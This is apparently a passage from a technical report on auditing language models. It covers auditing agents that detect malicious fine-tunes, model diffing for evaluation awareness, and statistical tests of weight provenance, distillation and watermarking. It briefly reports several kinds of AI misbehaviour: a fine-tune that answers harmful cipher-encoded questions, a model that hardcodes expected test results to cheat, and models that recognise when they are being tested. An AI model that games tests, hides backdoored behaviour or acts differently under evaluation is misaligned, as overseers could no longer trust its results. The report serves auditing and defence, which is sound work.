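Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often an agent would flag a harmless model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) included harmless models. Its agent could question a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, read the training data, and run safety tests. The agent audited eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 in every audit. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that scored above a threshold chosen to flag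 1% of the audits of harmless ones.

| What the agent could use | Malicious audits flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% |
| The above, plus a standard safety test | 35.6% |
| Questions, training data and a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| The above, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

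Comparing the two models' answers was almost useless until the agent knew what to ask. One fine-tune, for example, gave harmful answers only to questions written in a cipher. The agent could learn the cipher from the training data, encode a dangerous question and see that only the fine-tune answered it. An auditor with access to the training data should read it before writing any prompts.

The 56.2% figure, and with it the order of the last two rows, depends on a single audit. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false positive rate of 1% means one audit. If the threshold has to exclude that one too, the detection rate with all the tools falls to 6.2%, while the agent without summaries or code still flags 45.3%.

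### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the agent hardly used them. One tool let the agent give the model raw text to continue, but when the agent had to write that text itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of the investigations. The batches of ready-made inputs solved much of this problem.

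Other tools distracted the agent. One tool supplied summaries of earlier test conversations, many about sabotage. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only ordinary chat, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering the model towards honesty was worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

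The agent could also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong hint by finding features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already suspected cheating would have known what to try. Testing whether a tool's output contains a clue can therefore overstate how much the tool helps.

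More capable agents may use the tools better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the results could differ with a current one.

### Discovery and confirmation

How an auditor should compare models depends on whether the goal is to discover an unknown problem or confirm a suspected one. An auditor searching for unknown differences can accept many false leads as long as the real problem is among them. To confirm a suspicion, the auditor should state it in advance and test it on new prompts, with a harmless model as a control. Most of the internal comparisons AI companies have reported on their own models are closer to confirmation or explanation than to discovery.

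OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is an example. Researchers already knew that training a model on bad advice or insecure code could make it behave badly elsewhere. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to trace this behaviour to features that stand for personas, or kinds of character. OpenAI later compared ranking features by how much their activation differed with ranking them by an estimate of how much they contributed to the model's answers. The top 100 by estimated contribution included more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. OpenAI expected ranking by activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many unrelated features.

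Anthropic has included such comparisons in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has sections on comparing the model's internals during training and on amplifying differences in its logits. The main concern was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this recognition "grew more salient during training". Some of the features involved were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

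The model sometimes said that it was being tested, so the researchers already had reason to look inside it. The internal comparison added evidence, which answers alone could not have provided, that the model's recognition of tests grew during training and affected its behaviour even when it did not mention them. Another Anthropic system card separates the two aims, with one section on "unsupervised model diffing" and another on monitoring chosen features.

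The 2026 system cards still rely heavily on comparing behaviour. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes the model as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. Testing only for sycophancy would not have revealed that side effect.

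The Sonnet 5 card also reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models do, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. Still, the model's ability to recognize tests weakens any comparison of outputs between versions, because a newer model could score better partly by recognizing the test. An auditor with access to both versions' activations can check for this by suppressing the relevant features in each and repeating the comparison.

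Internal evidence of this kind also has weaknesses. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, the model treated the situation as a test in about 6.5% of audit turns without saying so. That estimate relied on automatically generated explanations of the model's internal state, which can contain made-up details. The feature analyses also used various early versions of the model, so their results may not hold for the released version.

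## Testing from the weights whether one model descends from another

When a developer copies another company's model and trains it further, the model's weights and answers change, but the new weights tend to retain a trace of the random weights from which the original model's training began. Two teams that each train a model from scratch draw their starting weights separately, so an auditor who suspects copying can test statistically whether the two models started from independent random weights.

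Zhu and colleagues, whose shuffling test appeared in the opening section, call two models independent if each began from its own random weights, even if they share everything else, including their design and training data. A model distilled from another model's outputs can therefore count as independent of it. Even a correct finding of independence shows only that the developer didn't reuse the other model's weights.

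### Ranking the real pair among shuffled copies

The shuffling test ranks the original model among its shuffled copies by similarity to the other model. It assumes that random starting weights have no preferred order, so every arrangement of a layer's neurons was equally likely. It also assumes that ordinary training does not depend on the order of the neurons, so shuffling them before training would give the same finished model with its neurons shuffled. Under these assumptions, the same training was as likely to produce any shuffled copy as the original.

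If the auditor makes T shuffled copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies and measured similarity by the distance between the two models' weights. The p-value could not fall below 1/100, even when the original was closer to the other model than every copy was. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 copies and a comparison of billions of weights for each.

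The assumptions have to hold for only one of the two models. A developer who knows how its own model was made can test a competitor's without trusting the competitor, and a low p-value will still be valid evidence that the two are related. A high p-value is weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because a competitor who copied the model could have reordered the copy's neurons afterwards.

### Matching neurons instead of shuffling them

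A faster version of the test needs no copies. The auditor pairs the neurons of one model with those of the other, one to one, to maximize the pairs' total cosine similarity. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, each neuron should pair with the neuron in the same position. If the models are unrelated, all pairings are equally likely.

The Spearman correlation measures how closely the partners follow the original order:

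r = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in position) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five neurons and their partners are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. Two neurons are one place off, so the sum of squared differences is 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, only five give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. In a real layer with far more neurons, such as the 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B, a correlation of only 0.1 has a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

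The auditor can shuffle each layer's neurons separately, so the layers give independent p-values. These can be combined with Fisher's method, a standard formula. For example, two layers that each have a p-value of 0.05 give a combined p-value of about 0.017.

Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the design of Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared an ancestor. The matching test gave all 69 a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest ordinary number in the computer's format, while the p-values of the other 141 were spread evenly, as expected for unrelated models. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was first trained on.

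Comparing outputs did much worse on the same models. Two unrelated models had next-token probabilities closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2. Earlier researchers had also found the raw distance between weights unreliable, because some related pairs were further apart than unrelated ones. Ranking that distance among the distances for shuffled copies made it reliable, probably because the copies show what distance to expect from that pair if the models are unrelated.

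The researchers also tested Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral in 2024. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was again too small for the computer to store, while two other models of the same design scored 0.57 and 0.54. Mistral's chief executive had already confirmed the leak, but the weights show independently that Miqu and Llama 2 share an origin. Establishing which came first requires other evidence, because the test gives the same result for a parent and child as for two fine-tunes of one base.

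### Reordered neurons and reused layers

Zhu and colleagues deal with reordering by using a feature of most current language models. Each neuron in an MLP computes two numbers from its input, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and multiplies them after passing the gate value through a simple function. Anyone who moves a neuron has to move the weights for both values together, or the model's output will change.

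The auditor therefore matches the neurons twice, once by their gate values on some text and once by their up values, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Suppose someone has shuffled five neurons so that both matchings give 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. The correlation with the original order is −0.3, so the simpler test detects no relationship, but the correlation between the two matchings is 1.

This version of the test also works on models of different sizes and, with an extra step, different designs. GPT-2's neurons have no gates, so the researchers trained a gated layer to reproduce the output of one of its layers, did the same for a fine-tune of GPT-2, and compared the two new layers. The test gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹.

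The auditor loses the guarantee that the results are valid p-values, because two separately trained models might learn some of the same neurons, and both matchings would then agree on those neurons without any copying. Researchers can only check by experiment whether the results behave like p-values. They did across the 141 unrelated pairs, with values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

A harder check used two copies of the open model OLMo 7B that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens of training, the p-values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Zhu and colleagues count this as no false positives. At least one of four p-values would be as low as 0.03 about one time in ten by chance, but the steady fall is a reason to repeat the check on longer runs. For comparison, Llama 2 was trained on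 about 2 trillion tokens.

The double matching can also show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers of the 8B model with each of the 28 layers of the 3B model and counted a match when the value was below 0.0001. Fewer than one false match would be expected in these 896 comparisons. All 28 layers of the 3B model matched layers of the 8B model, in the same order, and layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match. Within the first layer, the 8,192 neurons that Meta kept seem to come from throughout the original 14,336.

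The method matched only 13 of the 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B. Judging by the spacing of those 13, the other three probably came from layers 24, 27 and 30 of the larger model. An unmatched layer is therefore not good evidence that a developer trained that layer from scratch.

### Fingerprints based on products, spectra and attention

Most other methods produce a similarity score instead of a p-value. They compare fingerprints, which are properties of a model that survive further training and identify its origin.

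HuRef, a method from 2024, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that the order of their neurons doesn't affect the result. For example, a model computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector. If these are (a, b) and (c, d), the result is ac + bd, and swapping the entries of both vectors gives the same sum, bd + ac. HuRef's score is the cosine similarity between the two models' matrix products. AWM, from 2025, aligns the two models' layers, then applies CKA to their attention weights.

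Spectral fingerprints use the singular values of each weight matrix, which also stay the same when someone reorders its rows or columns. The simplest is the Trace score from *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026). It measures the overall size of a matrix in every layer by taking the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, then measures how closely the pattern of sizes across layers correlates between the two models. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses the standard deviation of each attention matrix, which is nearly the same quantity if the weights average about zero.

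*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many directions each gate matrix effectively uses. Four equal singular values count as four directions, while one large value and three tiny ones count as little more than one. The method averages this number within eight groups of layers, from the first to the last, so each model's fingerprint is eight numbers. The score for two models is the squared correlation between their fingerprints.

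Attention fingerprints require running the models. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, it records how the changed word alters which tokens the model draws on in every layer, and keeps the three largest singular values of each change. It compares the two models with CKA. A model with 7 billion weights takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

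Zhang and colleagues tested their method on altered models alongside HuRef, REEF (which applies CKA to ordinary activations), and the plain cosine similarity of the weights.

| Method | Llemma, after long fine-tuning | Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights, then retrained | Lowest score with a parent after merging weights | FuseLLM and MPT, merged through output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
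| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.51 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| HuRef | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| REEF | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| ATTNDIFF | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Merging combines several models into one, often by averaging their weights. The weight-based scores work very well after merging, less well after long fine-tuning, and very poorly after pruning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also found that they did very poorly on pruned versions of Llama 2. Pruning can leave evidence of descent in the weights, but a single score for the whole model is a poor way to look for it. Zhu and colleagues' double matching linked 23 of the 24 layers of a pruned 1.3-billion-weight model to Llama 2.

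The last column is harder to interpret. FuseLLM apparently learned from MPT's output probabilities, and the zero in the first row suggests that it contains none of MPT's weights. Zhang and colleagues count the two models as related and the pair's high score as a success, but the models would be independent by Zhu and colleagues' definition. An auditor has to know which relationship a method is meant to detect before treating its score as evidence of copied weights.

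### Where the cut-off comes from

Researchers usually choose the threshold for a score by looking at models whose origin they know. Zhang and colleagues tried several thresholds on 36 relatives of Llama 2 and 33 unrelated models. At 0.25, their method flagged every relative but also eight of the unrelated models. At 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight relatives. In their summary, they report scores above 0.98 for relatives and below 0.22 for unrelated models, a much cleaner separation than in the full test.

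Adding more models changed He and colleagues' results in a similar way. On their first 29 pairs, every related or modified pair scored at least 0.91 and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. On 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 missed 3 of 30 related pairs and flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. Because the method uses only eight numbers per model, two unrelated models can score highly if the numbers happen to rise with depth in both. Using 16 groups of layers instead of eight lowered the worst score for a modified model from 0.91 to 0.03, so the method's robustness depends heavily on this setting, which the researchers chose using the same 29 pairs. They describe their threshold only as an empirical operating point.

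The best direct comparison uses 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models that AWM's developers assembled. *Spanner* (2026) introduces a distance computed only from weights, which works even when two models split text differently. It adds its own results and Trace's to those that AWM's developers reported.

| Method | AUC | Related pairs caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
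| Spanner | 0.991 | 97% |
| Trace | 0.959 | 67% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 87% |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.86 | 43% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% |

AWM got its perfect score on pairs that its own developers chose, and it can only compare models with the same tokenizer. With 90 unrelated pairs, a single false positive is a rate of 1.1%, so a method can only meet a 1% limit by having none. Even a method that meets it could have a true rate of about 3%, which matters if someone has searched hundreds of models for a match, because several unrelated models could match by chance.

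A method's measured performance can depend heavily on which pairs of models it is tested on. REEF's AUC is 0.778 here, 0.886 on He and colleagues' 29 pairs and 0.987 on Zhang and colleagues' 69 models. As with CKA, the threshold therefore needs a baseline of unrelated models that resemble the disputed pair. Without that baseline, it is hard to interpret a similarity score such as those that accusers cited in the dispute over the Korean model Solar Open.

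### What else can make two models look related

Unrelated models from the same developer make a particularly useful baseline. Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B are separate models of different sizes, but Alibaba trained them by much the same recipe. Trace gives such pairs clearly higher scores than pairs from different developers. Chen, Shang and Liu intended this, because they wanted to identify a model's maker as well as its ancestor, and they criticise AWM for scoring same-developer pairs as low as pairs from different developers. For an auditor investigating copied weights, however, AWM's low scores are the right result, and a high Trace score might only mean that two companies used similar recipes.

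Shared training data can have the same effect. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ask models 250 factual questions, project their late activations onto the vocabulary and count how many of the top tokens two models share. Models from three organisations that had trained on identical data resembled one another within the first 1% of training. The margin for error is also small. Copies of a model stored at very low precision scored between 0.82 and 0.85 against the original, while the highest score for two different models was 0.81.

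Names can mislead auditors too. The models called R1 distillations learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, but their weights started from other models. Wu and colleagues tested five of these models and ranked the documented base model first or second among the candidates for each. In a test by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B likewise scored 0.98 with a Qwen model. A fingerprint of the weights identifies the model that supplied the starting weights, but it can miss the model whose outputs were used for training.

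Once the shared origin is clear, an auditor may want to know how much training came afterwards. Most fingerprints can't measure this, because they give nearly every fine-tune a score close to 1. Chen, Shang and Liu propose a second score that compares the main singular directions of each matrix and focuses on those that moved furthest. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the same set of examples, the scores were 0.98, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.89. Alibaba's official instruction-following version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.21 against its base, so a low score is not evidence that two models are unrelated.

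A developer who expects an audit may also try to disguise the copy. Zhu and colleagues showed that HuRef fails after some changes that leave a model's answers intact. Their double matching still detected the relationship after those changes, and also after they retrained individual layers from scratch. *SELF* (2025), another spectral fingerprint, reports that attempts to evade it badly damaged the model but changed the fingerprint little. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model against prompts it had seen lowered its score on those prompts but barely affected its score on new ones, so auditors should keep some prompts secret. None of these experiments covers every disguise, and *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes weight fingerprints as typically weak after distillation or merging.

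### Rebuilding a family tree

In some disputes, each side says the other copied its model. A test that only detects a shared origin can't settle this, so the auditor also needs to find out which model came first. Public records often don't help. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin. They developed a method that infers from the weights which models in a collection were trained from which others.

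The method starts by measuring the distance between every pair of models' weights. Models that are far apart go into separate trees. Within a tree, parents and children tend to be closest. For LoRA adapters, the method uses the rank of the weight difference instead. Two rank-8 adapters can differ from each other by rank 16, twice as much as either can differ from their base.

Distance is the same in both directions, so the method needs something that changes steadily during training. Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest:

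kurtosis = average of (weight − mean)⁴ / (average of (weight − mean)²)²

The eight numbers −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1. The numbers −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4, because all their variance comes from two extreme values. Researchers found that the kurtosis of the weights rose during broad, general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning in the models they studied. They suggest that a broad dataset requires more varied weights than a narrow task does. If one model is a specialised fine-tune of the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

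Suppose models A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 4 apart. The shortest way to connect them is through B, at a total distance of 5, but any of the three could be the original. To choose a direction, the method penalizes any link that runs from a lower kurtosis value to a higher one. If A, B and C have kurtosis values of 9, 7 and 6, the tree with the lowest total runs from A to B to C. For larger collections, a standard algorithm finds this tree.

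Horwitz and colleagues tested this on four groups of 105 image models, with each group descended from five unrelated originals. A link counted as correct only if the method also got its direction right. Accuracy was 100% for adapters of varying rank, 96% for adapters of equal rank and 94% for full fine-tunes. It was between 83% and 90% when a group mixed adapters with full fine-tunes. In a separate tree of 121 models and five generations, accuracy was 79%.

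They also tested the method on five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developers had documented the order. It got three of the four links right but identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. The researchers first had to tell the method that each version came from more general training, which reverses the rule about kurtosis. If they had treated the versions as specialised fine-tunes, the method would have inferred the opposite direction of descent from the same weights.

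That is a serious weakness in a dispute, because the parties may disagree on this very point. The method also assumes that each model has one parent, which is false for merged models, and the tests didn't include language models. For now, kurtosis is at best supporting evidence of who copied whom, and dated checkpoints or training logs would be much stronger.

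## Checking origin and training claims without comparing weights

The tests in the previous section require the suspect model's weights, which a company that only sells access to its model rarely shares. The model's outputs can still give an auditor some evidence about whether it derives from someone else's model or whether the company trained it on another model's answers. Checking a developer's account of how it trained the model usually requires records that only the developer can supply.

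### Counting agreements with the alleged parent

A fine-tuned model often continues a snippet of text with the same token as its base model, even when the snippet has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses this tendency and needs only the models' answers. The auditor picks short random prompts whose next token is hard to guess and counts how often the suspect model's first token matches the alleged parent's.

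Unrelated models agree fairly often too, so the auditor also counts the suspect's matches with several control models that cannot be its ancestors. A z-test then checks whether the parent's lead over each control could be due to chance:

z = (a − c) / √(2m(1 − m) / n)

Here a is the share of prompts on which the suspect matches the alleged parent, c is the share on which it matches the control, m is the average of the two and n is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect matches the parent on 46 of 100 prompts and the closest control on 40. Then z is 0.86 and the p-value is 0.20, which is not evidence that the suspect came from the parent. If the shares stay the same over 1,000 prompts, z rises to 2.7 and the p-value falls to 0.003. The suspect has to match the parent significantly more often than it matches each control, and a standard correction sets stricter limits when there are more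 controls. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of models from the Hugging Face site, with 483 derived models in total. With 3,000 prompts, the test identified 80% to 90% of the derived models (its recall), and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct (its precision). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up weaker resemblances between models that were not parent and child. Precision was close to 100% when the auditor named one suspected parent in advance, as an accuser in a dispute would.

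Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four chosen at random, it fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included medical and coding models. As with similarity scores, the controls have to resemble the alleged parent.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a pair of models for which the test would give a false positive. Pythia 1.4B and its "deduped" version were trained separately on much the same text, with repeated documents removed for the deduped version. They chose the same token 79.8% of the time, while a real fine-tune of Pythia 1.4B matched it only 77.1% of the time. No unrelated control exceeded 64.5%, so the test gives the separately trained pair a p-value of about 0.00001.

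Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the training data, which probably raised the agreement. Random prompts might reduce this problem but can't remove it, because shared training data can make a model agree more with its alleged parent than with the controls even when it isn't descended from that parent. The auditor should look for a control that learned from the same data as the alleged parent, and treat the result with more caution if there is none. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test cases where developers try to hide a model's origin, for example by adding noise to its outputs.

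### Matching a model to a training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids the problem of shared data. It relies on the fact that language models memorise text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, because later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. They named it after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which traces of older writing remain. A developer who suspects copying does the following:

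1. Draw a random sample of its own training texts and note when each one appeared in the run.
2. Obtain the log probability that the suspect gives each text, and subtract the log probability from an unrelated reference model. This allows for some texts being easier for any model to predict.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between these differences and the texts' positions in the training order.

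If the developer shuffled its data at random, the order has no connection with a model that someone else trained separately, even one trained on exactly the same texts. A correlation beyond chance is therefore evidence of descent. For a correlation r over n texts, the p-value comes from

t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 over 1,000 texts gives a t-statistic of 0.3, which could easily arise by chance. Over a million texts, the same correlation gives a t-statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

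Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of the open Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three weakest results for Pythia came from fine-tunes that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Six models that had not been trained on either of two Pythia data orders all had p-values above 0.1, as they should. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data. The order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴, though the test took 256 million tokens of queries.

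The p-value depends heavily on the choice of reference model. In one comparison with 20 million tokens, it was 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a separately trained model of the same size and nearly the same training data. The original developer is most likely to have such a model.

About 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that this many tokens would cost $179.20 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. If a service returns only text, the auditor can estimate the probabilities by checking whether the model continues each passage correctly. With one attempt on each of 3 million passages, this method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B.

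A bigger obstacle is that many developers won't disclose their training order, for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. The auditor also needs to know that the order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect model first, sort its own texts by the resulting probabilities and present the sorted list as its training order. Publishing a hash of the order before the dispute would rule this out, because a hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.

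An auditor may have only text that the suspect model wrote, such as posts from a social media account. One of two approaches that Kuditipudi and colleagues tried for this case counts the phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data and checks whether later parts have more matches. This needs a lot of text. Even for an unmodified model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.002 only with 6.4 million.

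The other approach is to repeat the end of the training run several times with the data reshuffled, then check whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these copies. With 640 tokens from an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the median p-value was about 0.001, although individual results varied widely. In small models, the test lost its statistical power after the suspect model was trained further on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

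### Marks inserted in advance

Agreement rates and traces of training order are natural fingerprints, which arise without anyone planning them. An owner can also insert a mark. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers often mix up the terms "fingerprint" and "watermark", and propose using "fingerprint" only for natural evidence and "watermark" for inserted marks. An auditor can look for a natural fingerprint after suspecting that a model was copied, but a watermark helps only if the owner inserted it before the copying.

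Owners usually mark a model with a harmless backdoor. They train it to give a fixed answer to a strange prompt, and later try that prompt on the suspect model. Someone running a stolen copy can often block such prompts because they look odd. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) avoids strange prompts by having the model memorise 100 ordinary news texts. To check a suspect model, the owner compares the probability it gives each text with the probabilities it gives slightly reworded versions. A model that has memorised the text should give the original wording a much higher probability. The owner also measures this difference in a reference model trained on similar texts, and subtracts it.

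On unmodified copies of four models, the method recognised 97% to 100% of the memorised texts and wrongly flagged at most 5% of similar texts the model had not seen. Two backdoor marks worked 90% to 100% of the time. These figures count texts and triggers, so they do not show how often the method would wrongly identify an unrelated model as a copy. Xu and colleagues used public news collections, which another developer might also have trained on, so an owner who expects a dispute should use private texts.

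### Detecting training on another model's answers

A distilled model, or student, may pick up its teacher's way of writing even though it doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) used the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in a student's writing to identify its teacher, but the method picked the right one only about 50% to 70% of the time.

Later methods do better by measuring what changed in the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier checkpoint from the same family. They collect answers from several possible teachers and compute, for each teacher:

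score = (earlier checkpoint's average loss) − (student's average loss)

A model's loss on a text is lower when it assigns the text a higher probability. Suppose the student's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.90 on teacher A's answers and from 0.80 to 0.70 on teacher B's. The student predicts B's answers better, but it has moved further towards A, because its loss fell by 0.30 on A's answers and by only 0.10 on B's.

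The researchers tested the score on 19 students they had distilled from three known teachers. It identified the right teacher out of four candidates for every student, while the student's loss alone usually gave the wrong one. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models trained on R1's outputs. But when the researchers left out R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the score failed for all seven. Many companies hide their commercial models' reasoning or show only a summary, so an outsider could not easily run the test on those models.

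An auditor usually doesn't know whether the true teacher is among the candidates. The method therefore names a teacher only if the best candidate leads the next by more than a threshold on two sets of prompts. This rule identified the teacher of 13 of the 19 students. It missed six of the seven that had learned from Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers left a much weaker trace than those of the two reasoning models.

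*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It counts sequences of three to five parts of speech in each candidate teacher's answers and drops the sequences that all candidates use about equally. It then checks whether the student is closer to one candidate than the other candidates typically are to that candidate. This last check matters because some models write so generically that they resemble all the others.

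They tried the method on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two R1-distilled models. It named R1 as the teacher of all 12, with both mathematical and conversational prompts. Rawat and colleagues' method also got all 12 right with mathematical prompts, but it got none right with one conversational set and four with the other. When it used an already distilled model as the earlier checkpoint, it found only three of the 12 with either mathematical set. However, all 12 models share one teacher and come from two parent models, and the method had to name one of its ten candidates each time.

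Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead train many small "shadow" models, some on the alleged teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers. They then compare how well the suspect and the shadow models predict the teacher's reasoning, which gives a p-value.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Distilled models detected | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Output probabilities, an earlier checkpoint | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 when the threshold came from other teachers |
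| Jang and colleagues | Text only | 18 of 19 in mathematics, 15 of 19 in conversation | 0 of 19 in each |
| Chen and Du | Probabilities, many shadow models | All of those tested | 2%, set by the threshold |

The researchers measured false detections for the first two methods by removing the true teacher from the candidates and checking whether each method identified another candidate instead. Zero false detections out of 19 is compatible with a true rate of about 15%. Chen and Du's figure comes from one teacher and one kind of student. It also depends on the assumption that a suspect model that did not learn from the teacher resembles shadow models trained only on reference answers, which might not hold if the suspect learned to reason from some other source.

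### Innocent explanations for a resemblance

All these tests used student models deliberately trained on a teacher's answers. In a real dispute, the developer can offer other explanations for the resemblance. Two companies may have used the same public collection of answers, or hired people to write in a similar style. Chatbots also write a growing share of the web, so a developer can train on answers from a competitor's model without ever querying it.

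In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the true teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. Those answers were the student's only new training data, so they would have influenced it far more than 32 web pages among billions. Still, a detectable trace doesn't necessarily mean large-scale copying. The alleged teacher's usage logs would be better evidence of copying on that scale, because they could show who requested large numbers of answers.

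The test may also identify a relative of the student's real teacher instead of the teacher itself. Jang and colleagues found that adding sibling models to the candidates made the method much worse at identifying the exact teacher. Rawat and colleagues warn that many candidate teachers may have learned from one another. A report should therefore name a family of possible sources unless the test can tell its members apart.

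A statistically significant result can also be too small to matter. Rawat and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual characters more often than other models do, and looked for the same pattern in models trained on their answers. The effect was significant in all four models trained on o1's answers, but also in three of nine controls. It was larger in the trained models, at least 0.057 in each, than in the controls, where it was at most 0.037.

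A negative result also proves little. Jang and colleagues found that the methods they tried could fail to identify a model's earlier teacher after enough further training on other answers.

### Watermarking a teacher's answers

A company can make distillation easier to prove by putting a statistical watermark in its model's answers. A common scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the company's model slightly favours green tokens. A student model trained on the answers may pick up the same preference. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark with this property radioactive.

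To test a student, the company has it predict the next token throughout the watermarked texts and counts the green predictions. Suppose half the tokens are green and the student predicts a green one 5,200 times out of 10,000. Chance would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the result is four standard deviations above chance, a p-value of about 0.00003. The company must exclude predictions that the student could have copied from earlier in the passage, because these would be green even if the student had learned nothing.

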